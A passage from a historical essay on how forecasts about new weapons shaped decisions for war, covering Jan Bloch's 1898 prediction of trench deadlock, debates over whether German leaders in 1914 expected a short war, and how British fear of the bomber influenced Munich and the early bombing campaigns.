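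Documents from individual cases give his side a better answer. If a minister opposes war in May, hears in June that a new gun will win it in six weeks, and votes for it in July giving that as his reason, the historian has good evidence of what led to that vote without having to count crises that ended peacefully. The evidence does not show how common such decisions are.

### Where the views part

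The optimism thesis depends on what the leaders who chose war believed, and a retired colonel's enthusiastic pamphlet does not show what the cabinet thought. On the central case, Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, claims that German leaders in 1914 "did not misjudge the nature of modern war". If leaders privately doubted the weapon, the thesis fails for that war, unless they were still too hopeful about the war's toll.

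Scholars disagree about whether Europeans could have known better before 1914. Van Evera thinks their beliefs about war had never been further from reality, even though the machine gun, barbed wire and repeating rifles had already strengthened defenders. Fearon suspects that such judgements owe a lot to hindsight. Leaders tend to expect the next war to resemble the last few, and most European wars of the later nineteenth century had been short. Biddle's argument is also a reason to judge planners leniently, because they most needed to know about tactics that armies had not yet worked out.

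Lieber and Van Evera disagree most about whether leaders would have gone to war without their mistaken beliefs about weapons. What leaders did when their estimates changed is a useful clue. If a gloomier report from the general staff made a government hesitate, its beliefs about weapons were affecting its decision. If the government instead just looked for another reason to go ahead, the political motive was probably enough.

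Whether better testing would have corrected a mistaken belief depends on what the belief was about. Trials can reveal a faulty fuse, but they are less likely to reveal that an enemy will spread out, dig in and learn. Exercises against an opponent who is free to improvise might give some warning of that. Better testing would not change the decision of a government that already knows the odds and prefers to gamble. A government that has kept the peace because it overrates its enemy's new weapon may even become more willing to fight once testing reveals the truth.

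## Could the truth be known beforehand? Bloch's forecast of 1898

Jan Bloch (Ivan Bliokh in Russian) looked at the same evidence as other Europeans before 1914 and foresaw the deadlock, which makes Van Evera's harsh judgement of them easier to defend against Fearon's charge of hindsight. Bloch was a Warsaw banker who, according to Sapper's *Overcoming War* (2008), rose from humble Jewish origins to finance railways for the Russian state. He then gave up finance, spent eight years studying war, and by 1898 had published six volumes on it in Russian. The last volume, which summed up the rest, appeared in English as *Is War Now Impossible?* (1899), prefaced by a long conversation between Bloch and the British journalist W. T. Stead.

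When Bloch called war "impossible", he meant that the great powers could no longer fight one another to a decisive result without ruining themselves, including the winner. He did not mean that no government could start a war, and he left small wars and colonial campaigns out of the forecast.

### From the rifle to the trench

Bloch began with the infantry rifle. Older rifles burned black powder, which covered the battlefield in smoke and gave away the position of anyone who fired. Smokeless powder kept the view clear and the marksman hidden. Bullets had also become smaller and faster, and they now flew flat enough to hit anybody in their path for about 660 yards, where older bullets had passed over the heads of most men between the soldier and his target. A magazine let the soldier fire half a dozen rounds without reloading, and he could carry 170 of the lighter cartridges, compared with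 84 in 1877. Bloch estimated that the rifle of his day was five times as deadly as the French rifle of 1870, and that the next one would be forty times as deadly.

These multiples are much less reliable than they look. They resemble the scores that a Professor Gebler gave rifles for their technical qualities, with the German Mauser of 1871 set at 100. The French rifle of the 1890s scored 433 and the German one 474. Bloch inferred that with such rifles the losses of 1870 would, in theory, have been more than four times as high. But he also had figures from a recent civil war in Chile, where each company with modern rifles had put 82 enemies out of action and each company with old ones 34, a ratio of only 2.4. The comparison is rough because these were not the rifles Gebler scored, but it suggests that soldiers in battle got only part of the improvement.

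Artillery had improved even more. A shrapnel shell scattered 37 projectiles over troops in 1870 and 340 by the 1890s. Using figures from a Prussian general, Bloch estimated that if 10,000 men advanced 2,200 yards in loose formation against a fortified position, the defenders' guns would fire 1,450 rounds at them. These would scatter 275,000 bullets and fragments, of which 10,330 would hit. He concluded that every man might be struck, but that would require the hits to be spread almost perfectly evenly. If they fell at random, some men would be hit several times and about 36% would not be hit, though the attack would still fail after losing nearly two-thirds of its men.

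The survivors would then come under rifle fire. On the estimates Bloch used, a hundred men in a trench could put 336 of 400 attackers out of action as they crossed 300 yards, leaving 64 to fight the hundred with bayonets. To reach the trench in equal numbers, the attackers would need to start with eight men for each defender. Neither side in a European war could expect that advantage along a whole front, because by Bloch's count Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy could raise 5.1 million men, and France and Russia 5.4 million.

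Both armies would therefore dig. A man in a trench shows only his head and hands, about an eighth of his height, and Bloch predicted that the spade would be "as indispensable to a soldier as his rifle". Generals would at first attack in the old way and lose huge numbers of men. After that the armies would face each other across a strip of ground that nobody could cross. An invader who did advance would meet more earthworks and modern fortresses, each of which would take at least 120 days to capture.

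### From the trench to the bread queue

Bloch considered the economic obstacles more serious than the military ones. He cited the opinion of Helmuth von Moltke, who had directed the Prussian armies in 1870, that the next war would take at least two years to decide. At eight shillings a day for each soldier, ten million men would cost £4 million a day, or £1,460 million a year. All the European wars from Waterloo to 1878 had cost £1,250 million. Governments would try to borrow, but the price of securities would fall by a quarter to a half as soon as war began. They would then print money, and prices would rise. The daily cost of each soldier might reach nearly twenty shillings, bringing the total to nearly £10 million a day.

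Bloch also expected food to run short, and he summed up the future of war as "not fighting, but famine". With only its own wheat, Germany would have been without bread for 102 days in 1895, and a war with Russia would cut off one of its main suppliers. The army would take at least half of the able-bodied farm workers, and mobilisation would disrupt the railways that fed the cities. Bloch expected the industrial districts to go hungry first and, because socialists were strongest there, he expected revolution to follow.

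The military part of this argument rested on range trials, shell counts and some experience of combat. For the last part, Bloch had almost nothing to measure. He assumed that city dwellers were more nervous than their ancestors and would not put up with hardship for long, but had no way of finding out how long a modern population would endure a war it believed it had to win.

### What the soldiers replied

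By Bloch's account, the Russian emperor had the war minister put the book before a council of experts. The council found some mistakes but thought every staff officer should have the book. The one strong disagreement was over the bayonet, which Bloch considered obsolete. General Dragomirov, a veteran, insisted that cold steel would always decide a battle in the end. Bloch replied that it had caused only 1% of German deaths in the war of 1870–71, and doubted that future enemies would get within a hundred yards of each other.

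Civilians had less reason to resist Bloch's forecast. Stead's *Has War Become Impossible?* (1899) presented a conversation with Bloch to readers of the *Review of Reviews*. In November 1899 a reviewer in *The Spectator* saw no reason to doubt that the rifle of the future would be forty times as effective as that of 1870. Sapper credits Bloch with giving impetus to the 1899 peace conference at The Hague. Bloch wanted the powers to appoint soldiers and economists to investigate whether a great war was still practicable. The delegates agreed on a court of arbitration but not on limiting armaments. In 1901 Bloch put his case to British officers at the Royal United Services Institution in London. He died in January 1902.

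Many professional soldiers accepted that firepower had grown but denied that it made attack hopeless. Bloch set out several of their objections in his book. They argued that frightened men would aim badly, however good their rifles, and that real battlefields, unlike firing ranges, had woods and hollows to shelter an attacker. They also pointed out that infantry had taken heavy losses in the war of 1870 and still won. Bloch answered that a man who rested his rifle on the edge of a trench hardly needed to aim, that observers in balloons would find troops behind cover, and that an army of hastily recalled reservists would not bear what the regulars of 1870 had borne.

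Bloch discussed two German generals who had started to work out how to attack under such fire. One, Müller, thought soldiers would have to scatter, creep from cover to cover and burrow "as moles". The other, Janson, wanted artillery to bombard the position first. Small units would then move forward in the dark, dig in, and attack the next day after heavy rifle fire. Bloch did not believe this would work, and Janson himself was not sure, since his plan assumed the defenders would already be in disorder.

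They had nevertheless described much of what Biddle calls the modern system. Bloch's estimate for the 400 attackers assumes that the hundred men in the trench can shoot undisturbed. He was right about what would happen to troops who attacked without suppressing the defence, but wrong to treat the difficulty as permanent. Armies needed most of the First World War to overcome it, so his mistake would have made little difference to a general planning a campaign in 1914.

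### Two wars that officers could read either way

The Boer War broke out in October 1899 between Britain and two small Boer republics in southern Africa, whose mounted farmers had modern rifles. *Learning the Hard Way, or Not at All* describes a British army unprepared for the country, for modern weapons and for the Boers' unconventional tactics. The Western Front Association's *From Boer War to World War*, a review of a book by Spencer Jones, recounts that British troops at Paardeberg in February 1900 suffered heavy losses to Boers in trenches that nobody had located before the battle.

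This looks like the war Bloch predicted, except that the British won at Paardeberg and then marched to both Boer capitals the same year. The Boers fought on as guerrillas until 1902, which prolonged the war but produced no line of trenches. A European general staff could also point out that the armies were small, the territory was huge and the Boers were unusually good shots. Bloch could not easily object, because he had excluded small wars from his forecast.

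British officers did change their methods. According to Badsey (2007), the cavalry received a longer-range rifle and a doctrine that included fighting on foot. Badsey thinks the view of most historians, that outsiders forced these reforms on reactionary cavalry commanders, depends on a partisan account of the war, so some of the evidence that officers refused to learn may be unreliable. Komhetscher, in *The Grave of Cold British Steel*, connects the lessons of South Africa with the British army's success in holding off the Germans in 1914. But much of that success came in defence, where Bloch would have expected riflemen to do well.

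The war between Russia and Japan in 1904–05 was a better test, because two large modern armies fought it with machine guns, barbed wire and trenches. The Japanese repeatedly attacked the fortified harbour of Port Arthur, with terrible losses, and it surrendered in January 1905. That spring they drove a larger Russian army out of its positions around Mukden, in Manchuria. Foreign officers watched much of the fighting. Many attributed Japan's success to morale and concluded that infantry could still take a trench if it had enough spirit and its commanders accepted the losses. They could say that Bloch had called such attacks hopeless, and that the side that made them had won the war.

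The same events gave Bloch some support. Port Arthur held out for months, and the battle of Mukden lasted more than two weeks without destroying the Russian army. Japan was running short of trained men and money, while Russia made peace after a naval disaster and in the middle of a revolution. But Japan had paid for much of the war with loans from London and New York, which suggested that a state could fight longer than its own savings allowed. An officer who drew only the lesson about morale was using the evidence selectively, but he could point to a recent victory, while Bloch had no example of trenches bringing a war between great powers to a halt.

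### Where Bloch was wrong

Bloch's worst mistake was to underestimate how long countries could keep fighting. The First World War lasted more than four years, and by 1917 Britain alone was spending over £4 million a day, though in money that had lost much of its value. Governments borrowed at home and abroad, raised taxes, printed money and rationed food. Women, boys and prisoners of war did much of the absent men's farm work. Bloch had foreseen the loans and the paper money, but he took them for signs of imminent collapse, and they instead kept the armies in the field for years.

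Bloch was also wrong about several military matters. He thought most officers would be dead within weeks and their armies would turn into mobs. Officers died at a high rate, but the armies replaced them. When Stead suggested that quick-firing weapons might use up their ammunition, Bloch answered that there was always plenty, but by 1915 the main armies were desperately short of shells. He also expected no military decision, but the war ended in one after attacking armies learned to break into trench lines.

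His prediction of hunger and revolution was closer to the truth. Both came to Russia in 1917, and to Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1918. Sapper credits him with foreseeing revolution in Russia. Yet he told Stead that Russia could bear a war better than its neighbours because it grew more grain than it needed. In 1917 the countryside had grain, but the railways could not bring enough of it to the capital. Bloch had warned of this problem with railways but did not see how dangerous it would be for Russia. During the war, *Science and the Great War* drew on his work to suggest that economic and financial pressure might have to decide the war if fighting could not.

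### Was it unreasonable to ignore him?

Bloch relied mostly on the published works of soldiers, so general staffs had at least as much information as he did. That counts against the excuse that nobody could have known. But people remember Bloch because the trench warfare he predicted happened. If the war of 1914 had ended in three months, his book would be a curiosity. A reader in 1905 had no sure way to tell it from other confident forecasts that proved wrong. Potgieter finds that the technological revolution in warfare began to appear between 1840 and 1902 but became really evident only in the First World War.

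Bloch also made himself easy to dismiss. He multiplied technical scores into casualty figures that he admitted were almost incredible, and he claimed that war was impossible when his evidence showed only that it would probably be long and very costly. His economic argument could also encourage the planners he wanted to stop. A general staff that believed his predictions of trench warfare and bankruptcy might give up on war, or it might decide that it had to win before the armies dug in and the money ran out.

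A government could be deterred by Bloch's forecast without fully believing it. In the earlier example, where the war costs 40, attacking is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 0.6. Suppose the government gives Bloch's long war only one chance in four and expects it to cost 160. The expected cost rises to 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 160 = 70, and attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 0.9. After Paardeberg and Port Arthur, one chance in four was not an excessive estimate. Although leaders had good reason to reject Bloch's claim that war was impossible, they had much less reason to leave a long deadlock out of their calculations.

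Governments could also have learned more about food and money without waiting for a battle. Bloch knew of only one that had tried. A French minister, Burdeau, appointed a committee of economists to find out how the population would get its bread in wartime. The military authorities objected, and the government suspended the inquiry indefinitely.

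## Did the leaders of 1914 believe in a short war?

Europe's general staffs were also making forecasts when Bloch published his. The German staff's forecasts matter most, because Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia in July 1914 and then attacked France through Belgium. Scholars long assumed that the Germans, like everybody else, had expected to win within months. L. L. Farrar popularised this idea in *The Short-War Illusion* (1973), which describes how the German assumption was tested from August to October 1914 and collapsed in November and December.

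Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, argued that armies all over Europe glorified attack and that civilians came to assume attackers had the advantage, although the new weapons favoured defenders. He quotes the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who expected a "brief storm", and a French deputy who declared in 1912 that the first great battle would decide the whole war. Such beliefs made conquest look easy and gave each government a reason to mobilise before its neighbours. They also made small shifts in strength look dangerous, so a state that expected to fall behind had a reason to fight early. Jack Snyder, another political scientist, similarly argued in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* that defensive weapons should have made Europe stable, but offensive doctrines left every state afraid of invasion.

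Some of the reasoning behind these doctrines was very poor. Van Evera cites Ferdinand Foch, a French general who claimed that better firearms helped the attacker. Foch imagined 2,000 men attacking 1,000. If everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the surplus grows to 10,000. But Foch ignored the protection that a trench gives defenders. Bloch's figures imply that if one bullet in 100 hits a man in the open, about one in 800 hits a man in a trench. At one shot a minute, the attackers would then hit 2.5 defenders a minute and lose 10 men. At ten shots a minute, they would hit 25 and lose 100. They still lose four men for every defender they hit, but they lose them ten times as fast, so they have a tenth of the time to reach the trench before taking the same losses.

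### The German and French plans

Alfred von Schlieffen, who ran the German general staff until the end of 1905, had to plan for war against France and Russia at once. In December 1905 he wrote a memorandum proposing to beat France first. Zuber's *Inventing the Schlieffen Plan* describes how a strong right wing would sweep through Belgium and northern France, pass west of Paris and push the French army towards Switzerland. Oliver Stein's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (1914-1918-online, 2021) adds that this was to take about forty days from mobilisation, after which the troops would turn east against Russia. Schlieffen never worked out the eastern half of the plan.

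The plan depended on railways to bring the army to the frontier on a fixed timetable and later carry it across Germany, on heavy guns to break fortresses, and on a slow Russian mobilisation. Russia was weak in 1905 after its defeat by Japan and a revolution, but from about 1910 German intelligence could see that Russia was learning to mobilise faster.

Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, changed the plan by adding eight new divisions to the defence of Alsace-Lorraine and deciding not to invade the Netherlands. His right wing then had to pass through a narrower corridor in Belgium, so he needed to seize the fortress of Liège almost at once.

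The French Plan XVII was mainly a scheme for assembling the armies by rail near the eastern frontier. It left the commander, Joseph Joffre, free to choose where to attack. His main weapon was the 75-millimetre field gun, which fired very fast and could keep up with the infantry, but he had few heavy guns. Joffre intended to attack while the Russians attacked from the east. David Morgan-Owen argues in *Imagined War* (1914-1918-online, 2025) that Joffre never expected one battle to win the war. His attacks had to hold German troops in the west so that Russia could advance into East Prussia, and the two offensives together might persuade Germany to negotiate.

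Terence Zuber, an American officer turned historian, denies that Schlieffen's memorandum was a war plan. He thinks Schlieffen wrote it to get a bigger army, since it used units that still did not exist in 1914. Many historians reject this, and Stein still treats the plan as the basis of German planning. Zuber is more persuasive about how the memorandum was portrayed after the war. From 1920, retired German officers published histories that presented it as a nearly infallible plan that Moltke had spoiled. These officers were defending the staff's reputation after a defeat, so their books are poor evidence of how confident the staff had been before the war.

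### Warnings from inside the German army

Moltke's uncle, the field marshal whom Bloch cited, warned of a long war in public. On 14 May 1890, aged 89, he told the German parliament that the great powers were too heavily armed to be completely defeated in one or two campaigns, and that a beaten state could fight again a year later. He said the next war might last seven years or thirty. The Spectator's *Two Speeches in the Reichstag*, written that week, called this the most appalling prediction yet made about the next war. He was also asking for money for an army bill that would add 18,000 recruits a year, and the Waikato Times' *Von Moltke* reported that the speech was said to have ensured its passage. A frightening forecast helped his case for the bill, though he had little to gain personally by saying that his own quick victories could not be repeated.

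The younger Moltke was gloomy about a future war in private, where he had less reason to exaggerate. Before he became chief of the General Staff, he told the Kaiser that the next war would be a long struggle that would exhaust even the winner. A letter in The Spectator (1997) quotes his fear of "risking all on a single throw". On 28 July 1914, days before Germany declared war, he wrote that a general war would wreck the civilisation of most of Europe for decades.

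The historian Stig Förster used such evidence to argue, in *Der deutsche Generalstab und die Illusion des kurzen Krieges, 1871-1914* (1995), that the German General Staff's short-war illusion was a myth. In his view, the staff knew that a war would probably be long and bloody, and wanted to gain as much as possible at the start. The officers were willing to risk such a war partly because their high standing in German society depended on their claim to be able to win wars.

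In 2007, Lieber concluded that German leaders provoked the war "with eyes wide open" to dominate the continent. *The New History of World War I and What it Means* (2021), a blogger's notes on the full article, gives more of his evidence. Schlieffen's war games never produced a reliable way to beat France decisively. By 1911 or 1912, the Germans were almost certain that Britain would join a war. The officers who best understood how long and destructive the war might be were among the keenest to start it.

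The Germans were less united than Lieber suggests. Stein finds that Moltke and the military writers Colmar von der Goltz and Wilhelm von Blume expected a long war, but Schlieffen was convinced that France could be beaten within weeks. Many of his pupils and many officials in the Prussian War Ministry thought that a war between armies of millions had to be short.

Even Moltke may have been right about the length of the war but too hopeful about its result. According to a History in Focus review of Annika Mombauer's book about him, he repeatedly told the government that Germany would probably win if war came soon, but could not count on victory after 1916. In December 1912 he summed up his advice as "the sooner, the better".

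Snyder replied to Lieber in 2008, in an exchange called *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I*. Defensive realism traces many wars to states' fears for their own security, and much of it is compatible with Lieber's evidence. Moltke's fear of Russian growth is the kind of motive Van Evera had described. If anything, expecting a long war makes that fear worse, because Russia's numbers would count for more in a long war. Lieber's evidence does weaken the older account's claim that everyone expected the war to end quickly.

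### What governments prepared

Leaders can make forecasts without acting on them, so their preparations help show what they believed. The best evidence that Moltke took a long war seriously is his decision not to invade the Netherlands. He wanted a neutral neighbour through which Germany could import goods during a British blockade, and called it a windpipe. He accepted a harder march through Belgium to keep this import route, which would have been of little use in a war of forty days.

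Most other German preparations suggest that leaders expected a short war. Moltke asked for the far larger stores of food and ammunition that a long war would need, but the War Ministry blocked him. The ministry assumed that modern economies were so fragile that whoever lost the opening battles would give up. Bloch had used the same fragility to argue that nobody could afford to fight. Germany had no body to coordinate its military and economic plans, and it set up an office to manage raw materials only in August 1914, after the industrialist Walther Rathenau pressed for one.

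Small stockpiles don't prove that officials expected a short war, however. Stockpiles are expensive, and German chancellors had kept army budgets down for years for domestic political reasons. Shell shortages are especially weak evidence. The armies ran short within months because they fired far more shells than anyone had planned for, and a minister who expected three years of fighting could also have underestimated the rate of fire.

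British preparations suggest that the cabinet expected a long war. Lord Kitchener, who became war secretary just after Britain entered the war, said it would last at least three years and began to raise a mass army that could not be ready until well into 1915. One historian later wrote that people did not take his forecast very seriously. Morgan-Owen replies that the cabinet accepted the new army with hardly any debate, which would be odd if ministers expected the war to end before that army could fight. The government also insured merchant shipping, steadied the stock market and bought up sugar. In mid-August Winston Churchill, the navy minister, ordered destroyers that would enter service in mid-1915 at the earliest.

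All this happened during the crisis or after the decision for war, so it is weak evidence of what ministers assumed when they made that decision. Some of it was a response to a financial panic. But it does count against the idea, from Johnson and Tierney's Rubicon theory, that leaders grow more hopeful once war is certain. Britain's allies were more hopeful, and some people in France and Russia thought British sea power would end the war within four months by cutting off German trade. The British phrase "over by Christmas", often cited as proof that people expected a short war, took hold only after the war had begun, as a reproach to men who had not yet enlisted.

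### August 1914

The first month of the war tested the belief that determined infantry could overcome modern firepower. Joffre's armies attacked in Lorraine and in the wooded hills of the Ardennes, often before their artillery had found the German guns. Machine guns and heavy artillery stopped them, and historians usually put the number of French soldiers killed on 22 August alone at about 27,000. Biddle's account of modern tactics explains the result fairly well, because the attackers were in the open and nobody was suppressing the defenders.

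These losses show that French doctrine was badly wrong about how to attack, but not that French leaders had expected a short war. An officer could believe in attacking whatever the losses and still expect to fight for years. Foch, whose arithmetic was faulty, had also written that wars since Napoleon absorbed all of a nation's resources.

The German plan failed about six weeks into the war, at the Marne. By then the right wing was exhausted from weeks of marching and had too few divisions. Joffre could move troops towards Paris on his own railways, while the Germans had to advance on foot beyond theirs. The elder Moltke had foreseen something like this. He thought that once every state had good railways, they would help defenders more than attackers, and that nobody was likely to repeat the German victory of 1870.

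### Believing in a short war, hoping for one and planning for one

A leader who believes a war will probably be short sees no need for large stockpiles. One who only hopes for a short war may also prepare for a long one, as Moltke did when he decided not to invade the Netherlands so that Germany could import goods through it. A general staff may also plan for a short war because it sees no way to win a long one.

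A staff's war plan can differ from what it expects to happen. In an invented example, a staff thinks an all-out attack has a 30% chance of winning quickly. If the attack fails, a long war follows, which the country has a 20% chance of winning. Attacking therefore gives a 44% chance of victory (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2). If the country instead stays on the defensive and prepares for a long war, its chance is 30%. The staff will choose the attack, even though it thinks a long war is more than twice as likely as a short one.

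False optimism can still cause the war. Suppose victory is worth 100, a short war brings losses of 20, and a long one brings losses of 80. A government that believes it has a 30% chance of a quick victory and a 44% chance of winning overall expects losses of 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 80 = 62, so it values war at 44 − 62 = −18. If it fears the future so much that it values peace at −30, it will attack. But if the true chance of a quick victory is only 10%, the total chance of winning falls to 28% and the expected losses rise to 74. War is then worth −46, and the same government would stay at peace if it knew this.

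The evidence suggests that in 1914 Moltke and several other senior German officers thought a long war likely, and planned a quick campaign because they expected to lose a contest of numbers and resources. Schlieffen's followers and much of the War Ministry did believe in a short war, but Farrar and Van Evera exaggerated how widely this belief was held. It is harder to say whether the General Staff overrated its chance of beating France quickly. Moltke's advice to fight soon suggests that it did, although his confidence came mainly from Russia's unreadiness and much less from any new gun.

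*El labrador y la serpiente* (2020), a blog that reproduces a chapter by the historian Holger Herwig, argues that civilian leaders weighed the alternatives and chose war before the deployment plans began to dictate events, so the timetable did not force them into it. In November 1914 Moltke's successor, Erich von Falkenhayn, told Bethmann that Germany could no longer win outright and should seek a separate peace with Russia. Germany fought on for another four years, so something besides the hope of a quick victory was sustaining its war effort.

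Historians have not found a record of Moltke and Bethmann discussing, before the German ultimatums of 31 July 1914, how likely a quick victory was and what would follow if the attack failed. Fire destroyed much of the Prussian army's archive at Potsdam in 1945, though some planning papers survived in East Germany and became available after 1990. A record of such a discussion would go a long way to settle the question. If Bethmann agreed to war because Moltke promised that the new siege guns and the railways would finish France in six weeks, that would be the best evidence for the optimism thesis. If he said that Germany had to fight even at poor odds, Lieber would be right that the error made no difference.

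## Did fear of the bomber bring war nearer or put it off?

After the deadlock of 1914–18, some airmen looked for a way to win a war without crossing a trench line. The Italian general Giulio Douhet made the fullest case for the bomber in *The Command of the Air* (1921). He agreed with Bloch that modern firearms had strengthened the defence, but aircraft could fly over the trenches, and he thought nothing on the ground could interfere with them. He concluded that even the strongest army in the Alps and the strongest navy at sea would not protect Italy's cities.

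Extracts in Air Force Magazine's *Apocalypse Then* (2013) describe what Douhet expected from an air attack on a city. About 20 tons of bombs would fall on the centre within a few minutes. Explosives would wreck the buildings, incendiaries would set them alight, and poison gas would keep the firemen away. People in other cities would hear the news, stop working, and force their government to make peace. Douhet expected this to happen quickly because he thought civilians were least able to bear such blows.

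Hugh Trenchard, who led Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) through the 1920s, also favoured attack over defence, and claimed that bombing did twenty times as much damage to morale as to property. The American general Billy Mitchell gave fighters a larger role than Douhet did, but he too wanted to strike an enemy's cities and industries directly. In July 1921 his bombers sank a captured German battleship, the Ostfriesland, which was at anchor with no crew to steer, shoot back or pump out water.

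Evidence about cities under attack was nearly as thin. Richard Titmuss reports in *The Expected Attack* (1950), a chapter of Britain's official war history, that only about 128 German aeroplanes reached London in the raids of 1917–18. The Germans dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain in the whole war, killing 1,413 people. The evidence on morale was that more than 100,000 Londoners had sheltered in underground stations night after night. An official committee in 1924 took this as a warning that the workers who ran vital services might collapse. But going underground during a raid was sensible in a city with hardly any other shelters.

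### Fifty casualties a ton

British officials needed casualty estimates to plan hospitals, graves and evacuation trains. In 1924 the Air Staff, the RAF's planning body, divided the 1,088 casualties from the night raids on London by the estimated 21 tons of bombs dropped. It rounded the result from 52 casualties a ton to 50, a third of them dead.

Titmuss's next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, criticises this figure. Another official history put the tonnage at about 24½ tons, which lowers the ratio to about 45 casualties per ton. British anti-aircraft shells caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush to a shelter caused another 28. Excluding these and using the higher tonnage lowers the ratio to 38. Two raids accounted for over 40% of all the casualties, and one disaster at a printing works for more than a tenth. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where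 the figure came from, but they still used it as a multiplier.

The tonnage was also a guess. In 1937 the Air Staff assumed that by April 1939 Germany would have 1,710 bombers able to carry 2,250 tons a day. It subtracted a third for attacks on France, which left 1,500 tons, and then reduced the figure to 644 tons to allow for weather, accidents and British resistance. That year a committee working on compensation assumed 60 days of bombing, with 600,000 people killed and 1,200,000 injured. At 50 casualties a ton, that would take 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day.

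| | Pre-war estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Less than that from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in night raids on large cities |
| Deaths per ton | About 17 to 24 | 4 or 5 |
| Civilians killed in Britain | 600,000 in 60 days | About 60,000 in the whole war |

Titmuss's *Arithmetic of Stress* gives the figures for what happened, which allow a rough division of the forecast's error. At the actual rate of 4.5 deaths a ton, the predicted 36,000 tons of bombs would have killed about 160,000 people, so the mistaken casualty rate alone made the forecast nearly four times too high. The rest of the error came from expecting too many bombs too soon. Even with the right casualty rate, ministers who trusted the predicted tonnage would have expected a catastrophe. The comparison is slightly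 unfair to the planners, because shelters and evacuation, which their fears had helped to bring about, saved lives in 1940.

After Italian aircraft bombed Barcelona in March 1938, during the Spanish Civil War, the Home Office raised its multiplier to 72 casualties a ton. It received better evidence about the middle of 1939, before Britain went to war. Figures for nearly the whole civil war there showed 17.2 casualties a ton, but Titmuss could not establish whether all the departments concerned saw them. A Barcelona psychiatrist also told the Ministry of Health that he had seen no marked increase in serious mental illness, whereas eminent London psychiatrists had suggested the previous year that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one.

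Officials did underestimate the damage each ton of bombs would do to houses. For every civilian killed, bombs drove about 35 people from their homes. The Spectator (1950), reviewing Titmuss's book, observed that this took the authorities almost completely by surprise. Hospitals, meanwhile, had sent patients home untreated at the outbreak of war to free beds for the expected wounded.

### Munich, September 1938

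In September 1938 Hitler threatened to attack Czechoslovakia unless it gave up the Sudetenland, its largely German-speaking borderland. Britain and France agreed to the transfer at Munich on 30 September. By then British leaders had been hearing warnings about bombers for years. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister and former prime minister, had told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". This was a fair judgement then, because Britain had no radar and its fighters were hardly faster than the bombers. In 1934 Winston Churchill, later the leading critic of Munich, predicted that bombing would drive three or four million Londoners into the countryside.

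The military advice in 1938 was discouraging for more than one reason. In March the chiefs of staff told ministers that neither Britain nor France could stop Germany from overrunning Czechoslovakia, and that only a long war could restore it. On 20 September General Hastings Ismay, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, advised that if war had to come, it would be better to fight in six to twelve months, when air defence would be stronger. Most British fighter squadrons still flew biplanes. Joseph Vuillemin, head of the French air force, expected Germany to destroy his force within weeks. The London police had asked for about 17,000 regular soldiers to control the crowds they expected to flee.

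On 24 September, just back from meeting Hitler, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain told the cabinet about his flight up the Thames. He said he had imagined a German bomber on the same course and had asked himself what protection Britain could give the thousands of homes below.

The German air force was far less confident. Hellmuth Felmy, the general responsible for planning air operations against Britain, reported that same week that his forces could not carry out a war of destruction. His bombers could not carry heavy loads far into Britain from bases in Germany, and he could expect only to disrupt life there. This weakness was one reason Hitler negotiated instead of attacking. British ministers did not have Felmy's report, but their own Air Staff's estimate of 644 tons a day was for April 1939, more than six months later.

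British leaders' false belief about the bomber weighed on them, but it is much less certain that they would have fought without it. Chamberlain thought Hitler's demands were limited, and many people in Britain felt that the Sudeten Germans had a fair claim to join Germany. Canada, Australia and South Africa did not want a war over the Sudetenland. Ministers also worried about money, about Italy and Japan, and about repeating the war of 1914–18. The chiefs of staff's advice that Czechoslovakia could not be saved would have held even if Germany had owned no bombers.

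In March 1939 the Air Ministry raised its estimate of German bombing to 700 tons a day for the first fortnight, yet Britain went to war that September. Fear of bombing was therefore not enough by itself to keep the peace. Hitler had occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March, and few ministers still believed that concessions would satisfy him. The government still expected war to be very destructive, but it saw less value in staying at peace. The comparison with 1938 is imperfect because British defences had also improved, with many more modern fighters and a chain of radar stations along the east coast.

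Fear of the bomber most likely strengthened a case for concessions that already had other support, and so helped to put off a war in 1938. But it may also have brought the war of 1939 nearer. Felmy had noticed the British digging trenches and handing out gas masks during the 1938 crisis, and in May 1939 he speculated about what the threat of terror bombing might achieve against London. In August Hitler told his generals that he had seen his opponents at Munich and thought little of them. Germany had also gained Czech tanks and arms factories. Historians still disagree about which side used the extra year better.

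### The theory in use

Germany made the first long attempt to bomb Britain into submission. *The Command of the Air by Giulio Douhet*, a retrospective on the book, says that early warning and fighters caused such losses in 1940 that the Germans switched to bombing at night. The night bombers did get through, and a despatch in The Gazette explains why they were hard to stop. A fighter's own radar had a range of at most three and a half miles, so a controller on the ground had to guide the pilot almost all the way to the bomber. But London went on working, and the government did not seek peace.

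The RAF had watched this happen and still expected bombing to break the Germans. It too had given up daylight attacks after heavy losses, and crews returning from night raids reported that they had hit their targets. In August 1941 David Butt, a civil servant, checked such reports against about 650 photographs taken from the bombers in June and July. He found that only one in three of the aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked the target had come within five miles of it, and only one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. Five miles was a generous standard, since a circle of that radius covers 79 square miles.

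RAF commanders disputed Butt's statistics and ordered their own study. According to Fandom's *Butt Report*, the study used the damage to British cities to calculate that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns. Planners were again extrapolating from limited experience. The RAF turned to bombing whole cities, which it could find more often. Accuracy improved slowly. According to *The Bomber War*, an official history from the Government of Canada, only five of the 468 bombing photographs plotted from one later raid on Berlin were within three miles of the aiming point, though the raid still destroyed more than 2,000 houses.

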